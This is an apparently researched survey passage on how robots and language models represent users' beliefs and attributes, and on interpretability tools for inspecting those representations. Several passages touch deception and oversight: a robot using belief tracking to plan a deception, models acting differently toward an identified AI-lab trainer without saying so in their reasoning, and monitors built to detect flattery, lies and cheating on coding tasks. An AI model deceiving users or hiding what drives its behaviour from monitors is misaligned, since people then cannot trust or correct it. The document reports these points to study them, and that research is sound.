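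The plan now branches on what the human does. If the human asks, the robot answers, and if the human does nothing, the robot tells them that box 2 is empty. If there is a second cube on the main table, the robot can avoid the problem without speaking. It holds that cube until the human returns, then puts it in box 1 in front of them. Since cubes from the same table belong together, the human can work out where the red one is. The group's earlier planner would have made the robot speak as soon as the human returned.

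Keeping track of what someone might suspect requires a lot of computation. If the robot has m options at each step, takes up to K actions while alone, and the human then has b options, the work grows roughly as b × m^K. With opaque boxes, the planner took 14 seconds for two cubes and about 16 minutes for three cubes. When the researchers let the robot take up to four actions alone instead of two, three cubes took about three and a half hours. The robot can prepare such plans in advance, but the researchers recommend the method only for short, face-to-face tasks. They tested this planner without users.

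### Trials with people

Ferreira and colleagues tested whether tracking beliefs improves a conversation. Six participants, about 25 years old on average, spoke to a robot in a simulated three-room flat and asked it to move objects. In 30 per cent of the dialogues, the researchers planted a false belief by giving the participant the wrong location for an object they could not see.

The robot used one of four programs to choose its replies. Two followed hand-written rules, and the other two followed policies learned from 60 practice dialogues with expert users. During learning, the robot lost a point for every turn and gained 20 for carrying out the right command. One program of each type could also check whether the user's description matched different objects in the user's record and the robot's own, and tell the user if it did. Each participant had ten dialogues with each program, 240 in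 total.

| Program | Success rate with a false belief | Robot's turns with a false belief | Success rate without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0.72 | 6.67 | 0.85 |
| Hand-written rules and belief tracking | 0.83 | 5.61 | 0.86 |
| Learned policy | 0.83 | 5.94 | 0.93 |
| Learned policy and belief tracking | 0.83 | 4.78 | 0.93 |

Belief tracking shortened the dialogues that involved a false belief by about one turn. It raised the success rate only for the hand-written rules, from 0.72 to 0.83, and with only about 18 such dialogues per program, that amounts to about two more successes. The confidence intervals on these rates were about 0.2, wider than the difference, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that the comparison may not be meaningful. The trial can't establish that belief tracking makes success more likely, or show how the robot would deal with false beliefs that people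 had formed themselves. It does suggest that belief tracking did no harm when there was no false belief.

The transcripts help explain why the learned policy did well without belief tracking. When a user asked for the book on her bedside table, the program without tracking offered her the red book that was now there. She said she wanted the brown one, and the robot found it in the kitchen. The colour was enough to identify the book, so the robot could ignore the wrong location. The program with tracking told her at once that the brown book had moved, but its learned version did this less consistently than the hand-written one and sometimes just carried out the command.

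Speaking up is useful only if people believe the robot. In *Can You Handle The Truth?* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 98 people looked for coloured balls with a Pepper robot. Each participant saw three balls go into three boxes, then left to fill in a questionnaire while the experimenter swapped two of the balls. The participant then asked Pepper for the balls in a particular order. Pepper told 50 of the participants that their belief was out of date and went along with the mistake for the other 48.

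Only eight of the 50 accepted the correction. The two groups gave the robot similar ratings for trust, warmth and competence. They also didn't differ on whether it had taken their initial belief into account, although only one group had heard it correct them. The eight rated the robot as more morally trustworthy than the other 42 did, but they may have been more trusting to begin with. A rule that updates a person's entry as soon as the robot tells them something would have made the entry false for most of these participants. Hellou and colleagues avoided this error by having the robot also record whether the person said yes or no, much as Clodic and colleagues had proposed.

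Some participants said they were suspicious of the correction or trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Several wanted a fuller explanation of what might have happened to the balls. Hellou and colleagues suggest that the robot could say it saw the experimenter swap them. Their experiment only compared correcting with complying, so it did not test whether showing people the robot's reasoning helps.

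Many of the same researchers studied transparency more directly in *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?* (Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues, 2025). Their robot collects and delivers several items while estimating where the user thinks the items are and the order in which the user wants them. In a study with 110 people, a robot that took these beliefs and desires into account was more transparent and caused fewer misunderstandings. "Transparent" here means people can understand what the robot intends, can do and is doing. This is evidence that using a model of the user can make a robot's behaviour easier to follow, which is different from letting the user read that model.

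A robot may not need a model of its user to affect people's trust. Romeo, McKenna and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Collaboration*, ran an online maze task with three versions of a robot. One was neutral, one explained its reasoning in technical terms, and one only imitated theory of mind. The imitation changed people's decisions and their trust. Users' impressions are therefore a poor test of whether a robot's account of its reasoning is true. Bauer, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed eight studies of theory of mind in robots, including the one by Angelopoulos and colleagues. All eight asked people to evaluate the robot, but none examined whether its explanations matched its internal reasoning.

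### Adding a language model

Recent robots use language models to overcome the limited vocabulary of symbolic records. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. The robot keeps explicit records of the objects it can recognise, the objects it currently detects, and the actions it can perform. When the user asks why it can't grasp a "greenish cup", a language model matches the phrase to the entry for a green mug and searches the records for what is preventing the grasp. The robot may not know this kind of object, may not have detected one in the room, may never have learned the action, or may be waiting for a condition to be met. The search may also find that nothing is stopping it.

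The user can then correct the robot. If it refuses to take something out of a microwave because the door is listed as closed in its record, the user can say that the door is open, and the language model overwrites the entry. If an object is missing from the record, the robot first checks its camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, it adds the object because the user says it is there, so a mistaken user can introduce an error. These corrections apply to the robot's record of the world, but the robot keeps no separate record of the user's beliefs. The language model only infers from each question how the user's beliefs differ from the robot's.

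Other systems do keep the person's beliefs or goals in an explicit form. *BeliefNest* (2025) is a simulator based on the video game Minecraft that stores nested beliefs, such as what one character thinks another believes, and writes prompts for a language model from whichever set of beliefs the researcher chooses. Its developers demonstrated it on false-belief tasks. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a human work on the same construction, but each sees it from a different side and the robot doesn't know the human's target. For each possible target, a language model generates the actions that a person would plausibly take, and the robot compares these with what the human has done. It then updates its estimate by Bayes' rule:

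P(target | actions) ∝ P(actions | target) × P(target)

The result is a list of possible targets, each with a probability, which the robot uses to plan and to decide what to say. An inspector can read the list, but the probabilities depend on the language model's plausibility estimates, which no explicit rule explains.

### What makes a record inspectable

The entry "no salt in the pot" in the robot's record of the woman's beliefs can serve to derive what an inspector needs. It has five useful properties, which not all of these systems share:

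- The entry has a place. It belongs to the record of her beliefs, so an inspector knows where to look and won't confuse it with the robot's own entry for the pot. The wheelchair robot has no such place for its user's beliefs.
- It has a stated meaning. Whoever wrote the planning model defined the fact and the values it can take.
- It has a traceable source. She acted, watched, looked or heard, and an inspector can check which of these last changed the entry. Such a trace is harder to follow when a language model supplies the probabilities.
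- It has a known effect on behaviour. If an inspector changed the entry to "salt in the pot", the robot would no longer need to tell her about the salt. With a learned policy like the one in the dialogue trial, the effect is less predictable, since the robot may detect a false belief and not mention it.
- The robot can retract it. When she learns about the salt, the new value replaces the old one and the planner uses it from then on. But as the experiment with the coloured balls suggests, the robot should first check that she has accepted the correction.

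The designers of these robots, including Lemaignan and colleagues, wanted smoother cooperation and easier debugging. None of these trials tested whether an inspectable record protects people from manipulation. The calculation that identifies which false beliefs a robot should correct could also identify which ones it would gain from leaving uncorrected, and a robot needs that information to plan a deception.

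## Reading who a language model thinks its user is

A robot's programmers decide where to store its record of each person and what every entry means. Nobody decides this for a language model, so researchers have to find its representation of the user in its activations before anyone can inspect it. The table lists the four main methods they have tried, starting with the simplest.

| Method | What it works from | What researchers train | What comes out |
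|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | The conversation and a question | Nothing | An answer in words, or a choice from a list |
| Linear probe | Activations at one or a few tokens | A small classifier for each category | A probability |
| Decoder | Activations from a whole message | A copy of the model | Answers in words to questions about the user |
| Belief Self-Distillation | Activations at the last token of a conversation | Two matrices, then small classifiers | 128 numbers, which the classifiers turn into probabilities |

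Anyone with access to the chat can ask the model who it thinks its user is. The other methods need the model's activations, so outsiders can use them only on models whose developers have published the weights.

### What a correct reading would match

Accuracy figures for these methods are hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers counted as correct. Some compared the readout with the user's actual traits, usually taken from a survey, and others compared it with the model's assumptions about the user. For the man whom Gemma 2 treated as a woman, the readout "female" is correct only by the second standard.

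For an inspector, the model's assumption is the better target because it affects the replies. A tool that had learned to predict users' actual gender might output "male" in this case, using any trace of his gender in the activations, even one with no influence on the advice he gets. That would hide the error he might want to correct. But survey answers are easy to collect, whereas researchers have to infer what a model assumes.

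Choi and colleagues infer it by measuring the model's revealed belief. They collect several replies to a question such as "What should I wear to my friend's wedding?" A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads each reply and picks the value that the first model seems to have assumed. For gender, it can choose male, female, non-binary or "none of the above". To reduce noise, the researchers shuffle the options, repeat the question and average the judge's probabilities:

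p(a) = (1 / Nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(judge picks a | reply i, ordering j)

Here N is the number of replies and m is the number of orderings. The revealed belief is the value with the highest p(a). If the judge is certain that six of ten replies assume a woman and four assume a man, p(female) is 0.6 and the revealed belief is "female".

The choice of question can distort the result. When Choi and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. They were using PRISM, a public collection of about 8,000 real conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, and found only two requests that worked on it, one for a Wikipedia-style box of facts about the user and one for the user's obituary. Even these worked only for gender, and only in the smaller of their two Llama models, which has 8 billion weights. The researchers kept a conversation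 only if both requests revealed the same gender, so the sample leaves out conversations in which the model's assumption changed with the request.

### Asking the model

The easiest method is to add a question to the conversation, such as "What gender do you think I am?" The model can reply freely or choose from a list. Someone has to interpret a free reply, but with a list, researchers can read the probability the model gives each option and average it over several orderings of the options.

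Choi and colleagues found that asking the 8-billion-weight Llama about its user often worked well, especially when it chose from a list of answers. They suggest that its developers had not trained it thoroughly to refuse such questions. It did worse on gender, which is more sensitive than most of the other attributes they tested. The 70-billion-weight Llama did much worse still. On PRISM, it gave the user's actual gender 26 per cent of the time in free text and 6 per cent of the time from a list. Random guessing would have done better, so a lack of information can't explain these scores. The model probably declined to answer or chose a noncommittal option. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable, but two models from one family are little evidence of a trend.

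Small models seldom refuse to describe their user when they are given a list of options. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, from the Technical University of Munich, asked three models with 7 or 8 billion weights about 13 attributes of their users. Refusals averaged less than 5 per cent, and the highest rate was 14.4 per cent, for Llama on political orientation. However, when the wording and the order of the options changed, about a quarter of the answers differed from the model's most common answer for the same conversation.

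A model that answers questions about its users can still be wrong about them. Neplenbroek and colleagues had Kimi K2.6, a much larger and more recent model, guess seven attributes of PRISM's users, and it answered for 7,481 of the 8,011 conversations. It clearly beat always guessing the most common group on only two attributes, gender (58.6 per cent against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). On education it scored 33.0, against 59.7 for the constant guess. It answered "male", "18–34 years old" and "native speaker" too often. These scores compare Kimi's answers with the users' survey responses, so they don't show whether it reported its own assumptions accurately. A model that assumed most users were young, male native speakers would give the same answers if it reported that assumption accurately.

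Models can also respond to a user's identity without mentioning it. The software a model runs in may reveal that identity, as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code does by putting the user's email address where the model can read it. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told 24 models who their user was and asked how confident they were that they would carry out their own decisions. When the user was Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, 22 of the models reported lower confidence than they did to users with ordinary names, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. In a more detailed test of Claude Sonnet 5, the drop was 5 percentage points.

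These models seldom mention who the user is in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30 per cent of its reasoning texts, but the newest GPT and Claude models did so in less than 3 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 per cent. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly about its user, however, its answers included specific achievements for 61 to 71 per cent of the famous people they tested. An inspector who monitors only a model's reasoning may therefore miss information that the model would give if asked.

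### Linear probes

Chen and colleagues chose not to ask the model, because language models often give convincing but false explanations of their own output. They trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B instead. The model is now old, and its results matter mainly as the starting point for later work. To turn the weighted sum of activations, z, into a probability, the probes use the logistic function:

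σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Each of the four age probes is a separate yes-or-no classifier, so their probabilities need not add up to 1.

Few real conversations came with reliable information about the user, so Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write 13,900 artificial ones, averaging 7.5 turns. For a male user, for example, they told the model that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this. As a check, they had GPT-4 guess the attribute from the finished text. Its guesses matched the assigned label in 88 per cent of the conversations for age, 93 per cent for gender and 95 per cent for socioeconomic status. It usually couldn't determine education unless the user stated it. The researchers dropped a non-binary category because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual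 orientation.

They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the conversations and tested them on the rest. One set of probes used the activations at the end of an added sentence about the user. Another set used those at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer.

| Attribute | Categories | Conversations | Accuracy with the added sentence | Accuracy without it |
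|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 4,000 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 2 | 2,400 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 3 | 4,500 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 3,000 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The probes lost little accuracy without the added sentence, so the information was there even when nothing prompted the model to describe its user. Accuracy generally rose in later layers. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the probes were detecting more than the words of the conversation, although in *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) a classifier given only those words did about as well. *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025), a follow-up by Chen, Wu and colleagues, found linear patterns for the same four attributes in several open-weight chatbots. They call the analysis delicate because the cues to a user's identity are subtle and easy to confuse with other differences between conversations.

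Real users are harder to read because they don't set out to display their age or income. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on PRISM and on a second collection of real conversations with users in India and the United States. They scored the probes with macro F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives every category equal weight. The best probes scored around 40 when choosing among all the categories of an attribute, and around 70 when choosing between two equally common groups, where guessing would give about 50. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to read. These scores are above the baselines but far below those Chen and colleagues got with artificial data. The models and measures also differ, so the artificial data may not account for the whole gap.

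The Munich group tested the effect of artificial data more directly by adding statements about the user before ordinary requests. In one message, the user mentions being short of money and then asks why people have to file tax returns. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on such messages reached an F1 score of 0.99 (on a scale from 0 to 1) on new messages of the same kind, but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Scores dropped similarly in the other two models. Some of the drop may come from a change of target, because the correct answer was what the user had stated in the artificial messages but what the model assumed about the user in the natural conversations. But probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on this second target, so the information was available and the probes trained on artificial messages had learned the wrong pattern.

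### Decoders

Probes require new training data for every new attribute, whereas the decoder that Choi and colleagues trained can take a new question, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?"

The training data, SynthSys, covers 80 attributes, from gender to how often the user exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Each example starts with a system prompt (an instruction the model reads before the chat) that reveals a fact about the user, such as that they exercise a few times a month. The user then sends a message whose answer depends on that fact, such as "How many calories should I be eating per day?"

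Choi and colleagues then measured the model's revealed belief for each example. They kept an example only if the belief matched the system prompt and was stronger than the model's default assumption, which they measured by asking the same question without the system prompt. This left 78,964 of 399,232 examples (about 20 per cent) for the smaller Llama and 109,514 of 421,632 (26 per cent) for the larger one. Without this filter, the decoder would have learned to report facts in the system prompt that the model had not used. The filter also limited the decoder's training to clear cases, which are less common in real conversations.

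The decoder starts as a copy of the model it will read. The researchers record the model's activations for the user's message but not for the system prompt. The question about calories doesn't mention exercise, so if the decoder can report the user's habits, the model must have carried that information forward from the system prompt. They insert the activations into the decoder's input in place of a row of question marks and add a question about the user. Training adjusts a small set of additional weights to reduce

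loss = −log P(correct answer | activations, question)

averaged over the examples. OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the questions and the correct answers. Choi and colleagues left six attributes out of the training data, including gender and age, to test whether the decoder could report on attributes it had not trained on.

A model trained to describe another model's activations can do considerably better if it starts as a copy of that model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the described pattern would occur. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49.7 out of 100 on its own activations, while Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from another company, scored 21.1. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored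 33.8, even with extra training to convert the activations into its own format. But the previous version, Llama 3 8B, scored 49.3. A close relative can therefore describe a model's activations about as well as the model itself can, so the advantage may come from having similar internal numbers.

On PRISM, the decoder for the smaller Llama matched users' actual gender 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for asking the model. It matched the model's revealed belief 73 per cent of the time, as expected of a tool that reads the model's assumptions, including false ones. The decoder, which was not trained on PRISM, predicted the revealed belief better than a linear probe trained on PRISM users' actual gender. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the probe, which used only the last five tokens of the input, while the decoder used the user's whole last message. The 73 per cent is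 also less impressive if Llama usually assumes that its users are men, because a decoder that always answered "male" would then be right most of the time.

The decoder was less useful for less sensitive attributes. When users' descriptions of themselves hinted at their country, occupation or religion, a decoder not trained on the left-out attributes did worse than asking a plain question and taking the free-text answer.

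The decoder for the larger Llama matched users' actual gender 47 per cent of the time, against 26 and 6 per cent for the two forms of asking. But on nearly the same conversations, Neplenbroek and colleagues scored 49.8 per cent by giving the same answer every time. The result therefore shows how badly asking failed more than how well the decoder worked. The score also compares the decoder's output with the user's actual gender, not with the model's assumption about it, because Choi and colleagues found no unbiased way to ask the larger model what it assumed. The decoder could have scored 47 per cent by accurately reading a model that is often wrong about its users, or by reading the model inaccurately.

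### Belief Self-Distillation

The Munich group's method, Belief Self-Distillation, tries to isolate the user model from everything else in the activations. The researchers take a few numbers from a model that has read a conversation and insert them into a second copy that hasn't. If the second copy then answers questions about the user as the first one would, the numbers must contain what the first copy assumes about the user. The training has four steps:

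1. The researchers ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user of a conversation. For each attribute, they average its answers over several wordings and orderings to get a list of probabilities, b.
2. They take the model's activations h at the last token of the conversation, in one layer. A matrix A compresses these 4,096 numbers to 128, so that v = Ah.
3. They give a second copy of the model a question about the user but not the conversation. Another matrix, B, expands v to full size, and they add the result to the second copy's activations. Its answers are the probabilities b̂.
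4. They adjust A and B to bring b̂ closer to b, and leave the model's own weights unchanged.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σₐ b(a) log( b(a) / b̂(a) )

Suppose the model assigns a 70 per cent probability to the user being benign and 30 per cent to the user being adversarial. If the second copy answers 50–50, the divergence is about 0.08; if it answers 10–90, it is about 1.03. Training therefore corrects a confident error much more strongly than an uncertain answer.

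Five of the 13 attributes are demographic, such as gender and income. The other eight describe how the user deals with information and with the AI system, including whether they trust AI, whether they mean harm, and whether they want the truth, confirmation or ways to persuade others. These eight matter for flattery and refusals, and the earlier probes didn't cover them. The training data combined ordinary chats with prompts designed to make models misbehave, because hostile users are rare in ordinary chats.

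The researchers trained a linear probe for each attribute to predict the model's most probable answer from the 128 numbers. They trained other probes on the full activations for comparison.

| Model | Accuracy, 128 numbers | Accuracy, full activations | F1, 128 numbers | F1, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
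| OLMo-3-7B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.70 |

Probes on random numbers were about 40% accurate. Compressing the activations to 1/32 of their size lowered probe accuracy slightly, by at most four percentage points, so compression doesn't improve accuracy for anyone who only wants to read the user model. Its purpose is to give researchers a small set of numbers that they can also edit and write back into the model.

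The method learns from the model's multiple-choice answers, so if those answers misstate what the model assumes, the 128 numbers will reproduce the error. The three models tested were small and rarely refused to answer, but the 70-billion-weight Llama's poor answers about gender suggest that larger models could be a worse source. The Munich group acknowledges that the answers may depend on how the questions are asked, and that the 128 numbers may not cover attributes outside the chosen list.

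The researchers averaged the 128 numbers over all conversations to obtain each model's default user. In all three models, this was a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leanings, a neutral mood and good intentions, though confidence was high only for the intentions. Llama 3.1 8B leans towards a male user when it answers multiple-choice questions, but when Choi and colleagues asked it for a story about the user, it nearly always wrote about a woman. The model may make different assumptions in different tasks, and may have no single equivalent of a robot's entry for a person's gender. Choi and colleagues concede that a model's true internal representation of an attribute may not be well defined. An inspector who sees "male" on a display therefore needs to know which question produced it.

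### Tools for reading any activation

Researchers have since built more general tools, which don't need a list of user attributes. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes decoders that can be asked any question about a model's activations. The researchers trained them on about a million examples from a mix of tasks, for four models including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. For Qwen3-8B, training takes only 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor. Anthropic contrasts this approach with its main line of research, which tries to break a model's computation into meaningful parts. The decoders give answers but don't show how the activations led to them.

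The answers have often been disappointing. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the public oracles for Qwen3 tend to be vague and to invent details when asked for specifics. About half of their free-text answers were too general to check, according to the summary in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026). Many apparent successes may be paraphrases of nearby text, because oracles are trained mostly to predict the words around an activation. An oracle that only repeats that the user mentioned a husband doesn't show what the model inferred from it. Better training data has helped only a little. When *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) replaced web pages with text the model had written, the score on its benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.274, where 0 is chance.

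The method that traced Claude's Russian replies to faulty training data requires no question at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train two language models together. One turns an activation h into a short description z, and the other, R, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

A description that leaves out important information makes the reconstruction worse. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations. The loss doesn't require readable descriptions, so the researchers first train both models on ordinary summaries of text. The descriptions stay readable afterwards. In tests on three Claude models, the descriptions mentioned traits such as the user's gender or occupation when the context implied them.

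Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 switched from English to another language. In each case, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the reply and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, references to Russian appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", so the word probably didn't cause the switch. The researchers doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle about the user's native language. Such a question could also have prompted the oracle to guess "Russian" without reading it from the activations.

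The method takes a lot of compute because it generates a description of about 500 tokens for each activation. Running it on every token becomes impractical for conversations longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an inspector has to choose which parts to read. The descriptions also get details wrong, and the researchers put more trust in themes that recur over several tokens.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) returns to asking the model, but trains it to answer accurately. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B an additional role in the chat, the observer, which shares the assistant's weights but answers questions about the assistant in the third person. They rewarded the observer only for accuracy, so it had no incentive to defend what the assistant had said. In one exercise, the observer saw a user's message and predicted what the assistant would do, and the researchers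 checked the prediction against five actual replies. In another, they gave the assistant a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to work it out from the reply.

They then tested whether the observer could detect flattery, lies, cheating on programming tasks and similar behaviour. The score is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

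| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Asking the assistant | 0.776 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Another model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Asking after general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Observer | 0.907 |

The oracle had access to the activations but was barely better than simply asking. Two larger models with the same training as the observer, but without Qwen's weights, scored only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests that the observer learned to use information from inside the model and not just general facts about how assistants behave. None of the tests examined who the assistant took its user to be. The closest was the flattery test, in which the observer had to detect whether the assistant had changed its moral judgement to agree with the user's stated opinion.

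## Whether a language model keeps its user's beliefs apart from the facts

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that antibiotics will cure her cold. The chatbot needs to keep this false belief apart from the facts, as the belief-tracking robots do with a separate record for each person. Most probes and decoders for user attributes don't test whether a language model does anything similar. Researchers have tested this mainly with short stories, because they can control what is true in a story and what each character has seen.

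### Two points of view in the same activations

In one story from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. In one version Noor sees the swap and believes the pitcher contains almond milk, and in the other she misses it and believes it contains oat milk. Zhu, Zhang and Wang follow each version with a statement, such as that the pitcher contains almond milk, and train linear probes to predict whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it. Whether she believes it depends on both the statement and whether she saw the swap, so a successful probe has to find activations that combine the two.

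The probes read the output of attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In Mistral-7B, probes on many heads could identify whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads did no better than chance at identifying what Noor believed, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80 per cent accuracy. For some heads, a single probe could also identify when Noor believed the statement but it was false, which is a belief divergence.

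To test whether the model uses this information, Zhu and colleagues steered the most informative heads towards that combination:

x′ = x + ασθ

Here x is a head's output, θ is the direction the probe found, σ is how much the activations usually vary along that direction, and α sets the strength. The table gives the share of questions about a character's belief that each model answered correctly. The last column counts a story only if the model got both versions right.

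| Model | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

Steering in random directions had almost no effect. Mistral became much better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, since the share of stories it got completely right hardly changed.

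These probes also need someone to supply the statement, so an inspector has to think of oat milk before checking what Noor believes about it. The reading may depend on wording too. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's representation of the facts in a story is fairly stable, but its representation of other people's beliefs shifts with changes to the prompt that shouldn't matter.

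### Tracing one belief through the layers

A probe doesn't show how a model works out what a character believes. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process in Llama-3-70B using short stories. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model has to say what Bob believes the bottle contains.

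The model first marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind. It attaches one copy of a mark to the stored information and later uses another copy to retrieve it, like a cloakroom ticket. The researchers call this a lookback.

| Layers | What the model does | In the story |
|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | Holds a mark at each character and object | Bob and the bottle are first, Carla and the cup second |
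| 33–38 | Holds copies of those marks at the word for the drink, next to the drink's own mark | "Beer" has the marks for first character, first object and first drink |
| By 34 | Copies the marks of the character and object in the question to the last token | The last token has the marks for first character and first object |
| 34–52 | Holds the mark of the matching drink at the last token | "First drink" |
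| 52–56 | Uses that mark to retrieve the word itself | "Beer" |

The matching happens in the attention heads. A head computes one list of numbers, q, from the token that is looking back and another, k, from each earlier token. The attention it gives to an earlier token is proportional to

exp(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. The product q · k is large when the marks match, so the head takes its information mainly from that token.

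Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying activations between runs on different stories. In one test, the correct answer for the original story was "coffee", its second drink. The other story had different drinks, and its answer was "tea", its first drink. Copying the last token's activations from the other story after layer 56 changed the original run's answer to "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 changed it to "beer", the first drink in the original story. At that stage the activations contained "first drink" but not yet the name of a drink, so the model looked up the name in the original story. A simple association between Carla and coffee would not explain the answer "beer".

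The correct answer to what Bob believes the cup contains is "unknown", and no drink has the marks for both the first character and the second object. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions but she can't observe his, Bob should believe that the cup contains coffee, while Carla still has no belief about the bottle. By layer 10, the model has given the sentence about who can observe whom its own mark. Between layers 24 and 31, the model uses this mark at the question's tokens to retrieve information about Carla from that sentence. The researchers think this information is Carla's own mark, which would let the model find the coffee when the question is about Bob, but they can't confirm this with stories that have only two characters. When they copied activations from a story in which Bob can see Carla into one in which he can't, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the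 drink.

The researchers found the same mechanism in Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, but they made the task easy. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only by acting or by observing an action, which is close to the rule programmers wrote into the Toulouse robots. The researchers also analysed only stories about which the model had answered correctly, and nobody in the Bob and Carla story has a false belief. They found signs of the same steps in a set of stories that includes false beliefs, but the marks were in different activation patterns. A probe trained on one kind of story could therefore fail on another.

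None of the three models consistently solved the stories that say who can see whom when there were three characters. Smaller models did poorly even with two characters. Llama 3.1 8B, which several of the user-attribute studies used, got 31 per cent of the two-character stories right, compared with 92 per cent for Llama-3-70B.

### A shared store and a switch

When a story gives both a belief and a conflicting fact, a language model has to keep them apart. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied this with texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They searched for a small pattern in the model's activations that would change the answer about Anna's belief when copied from another text. The pattern they found also changed the answer about the real cup, with 87 to 95 per cent of its full effect.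 The part of the model that holds the colour therefore doesn't separate beliefs from facts.

The models separate beliefs from facts at the point in the text where the question appears. When completing "The cup is", they usually gave the real colour. Steele and colleagues then inserted a small part of the activations from a text about someone's belief about a different object of a different colour. The models now gave the colour Anna believed the cup to be every time, and never the colour from the inserted text. The inserted part was a switch that selects whose view to report, and a different switch selects reality. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief switch reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality switch reduced correct answers about reality from 100 per cent to 2.

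Belief and reality share the pattern that controls the model's answer, but an ordinary linear probe could lead an inspector to conclude that the model stores them separately. In one model, a probe could tell perfectly from the colour words whether each came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality.

### What corresponds to the robot's record

The counterparts below combine the findings of Prakash and colleagues with those of Steele and colleagues, who suspect their switch is related to the lookback but haven't tested this.

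| In the robot | Closest counterpart in a language model | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| A separate record for each person | Marks that link a character, an object and its state, and a switch between belief and reality | The model has no set of entries for each person and looks up a belief when a question calls for it |
| A rule that updates the record when someone sees or hears something | The lookback to the sentence about who can observe whom | Training produced it, and it adds information to later tokens without changing earlier ones |
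| A full list of what the person believes | None | An inspector has to ask about one belief at a time |
| A comparison that finds belief divergences | None identified | A probe can detect a divergence if the inspector supplies the statement |

The second row affects how each system corrects a belief. If Bob later learns that someone has replaced his beer with water, the robot replaces its old entry. The language model's activations at "beer" don't change, because they depend only on the text up to that word, so the model has to rely on the later sentence when it answers.

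These experiments also cover only part of the robot's update rule. They include characters who see a change and characters who miss it, but none who sees that an object has gone without seeing where it went. The robot would write "unknown" for such a character.

### Belief tracking or shallower cues

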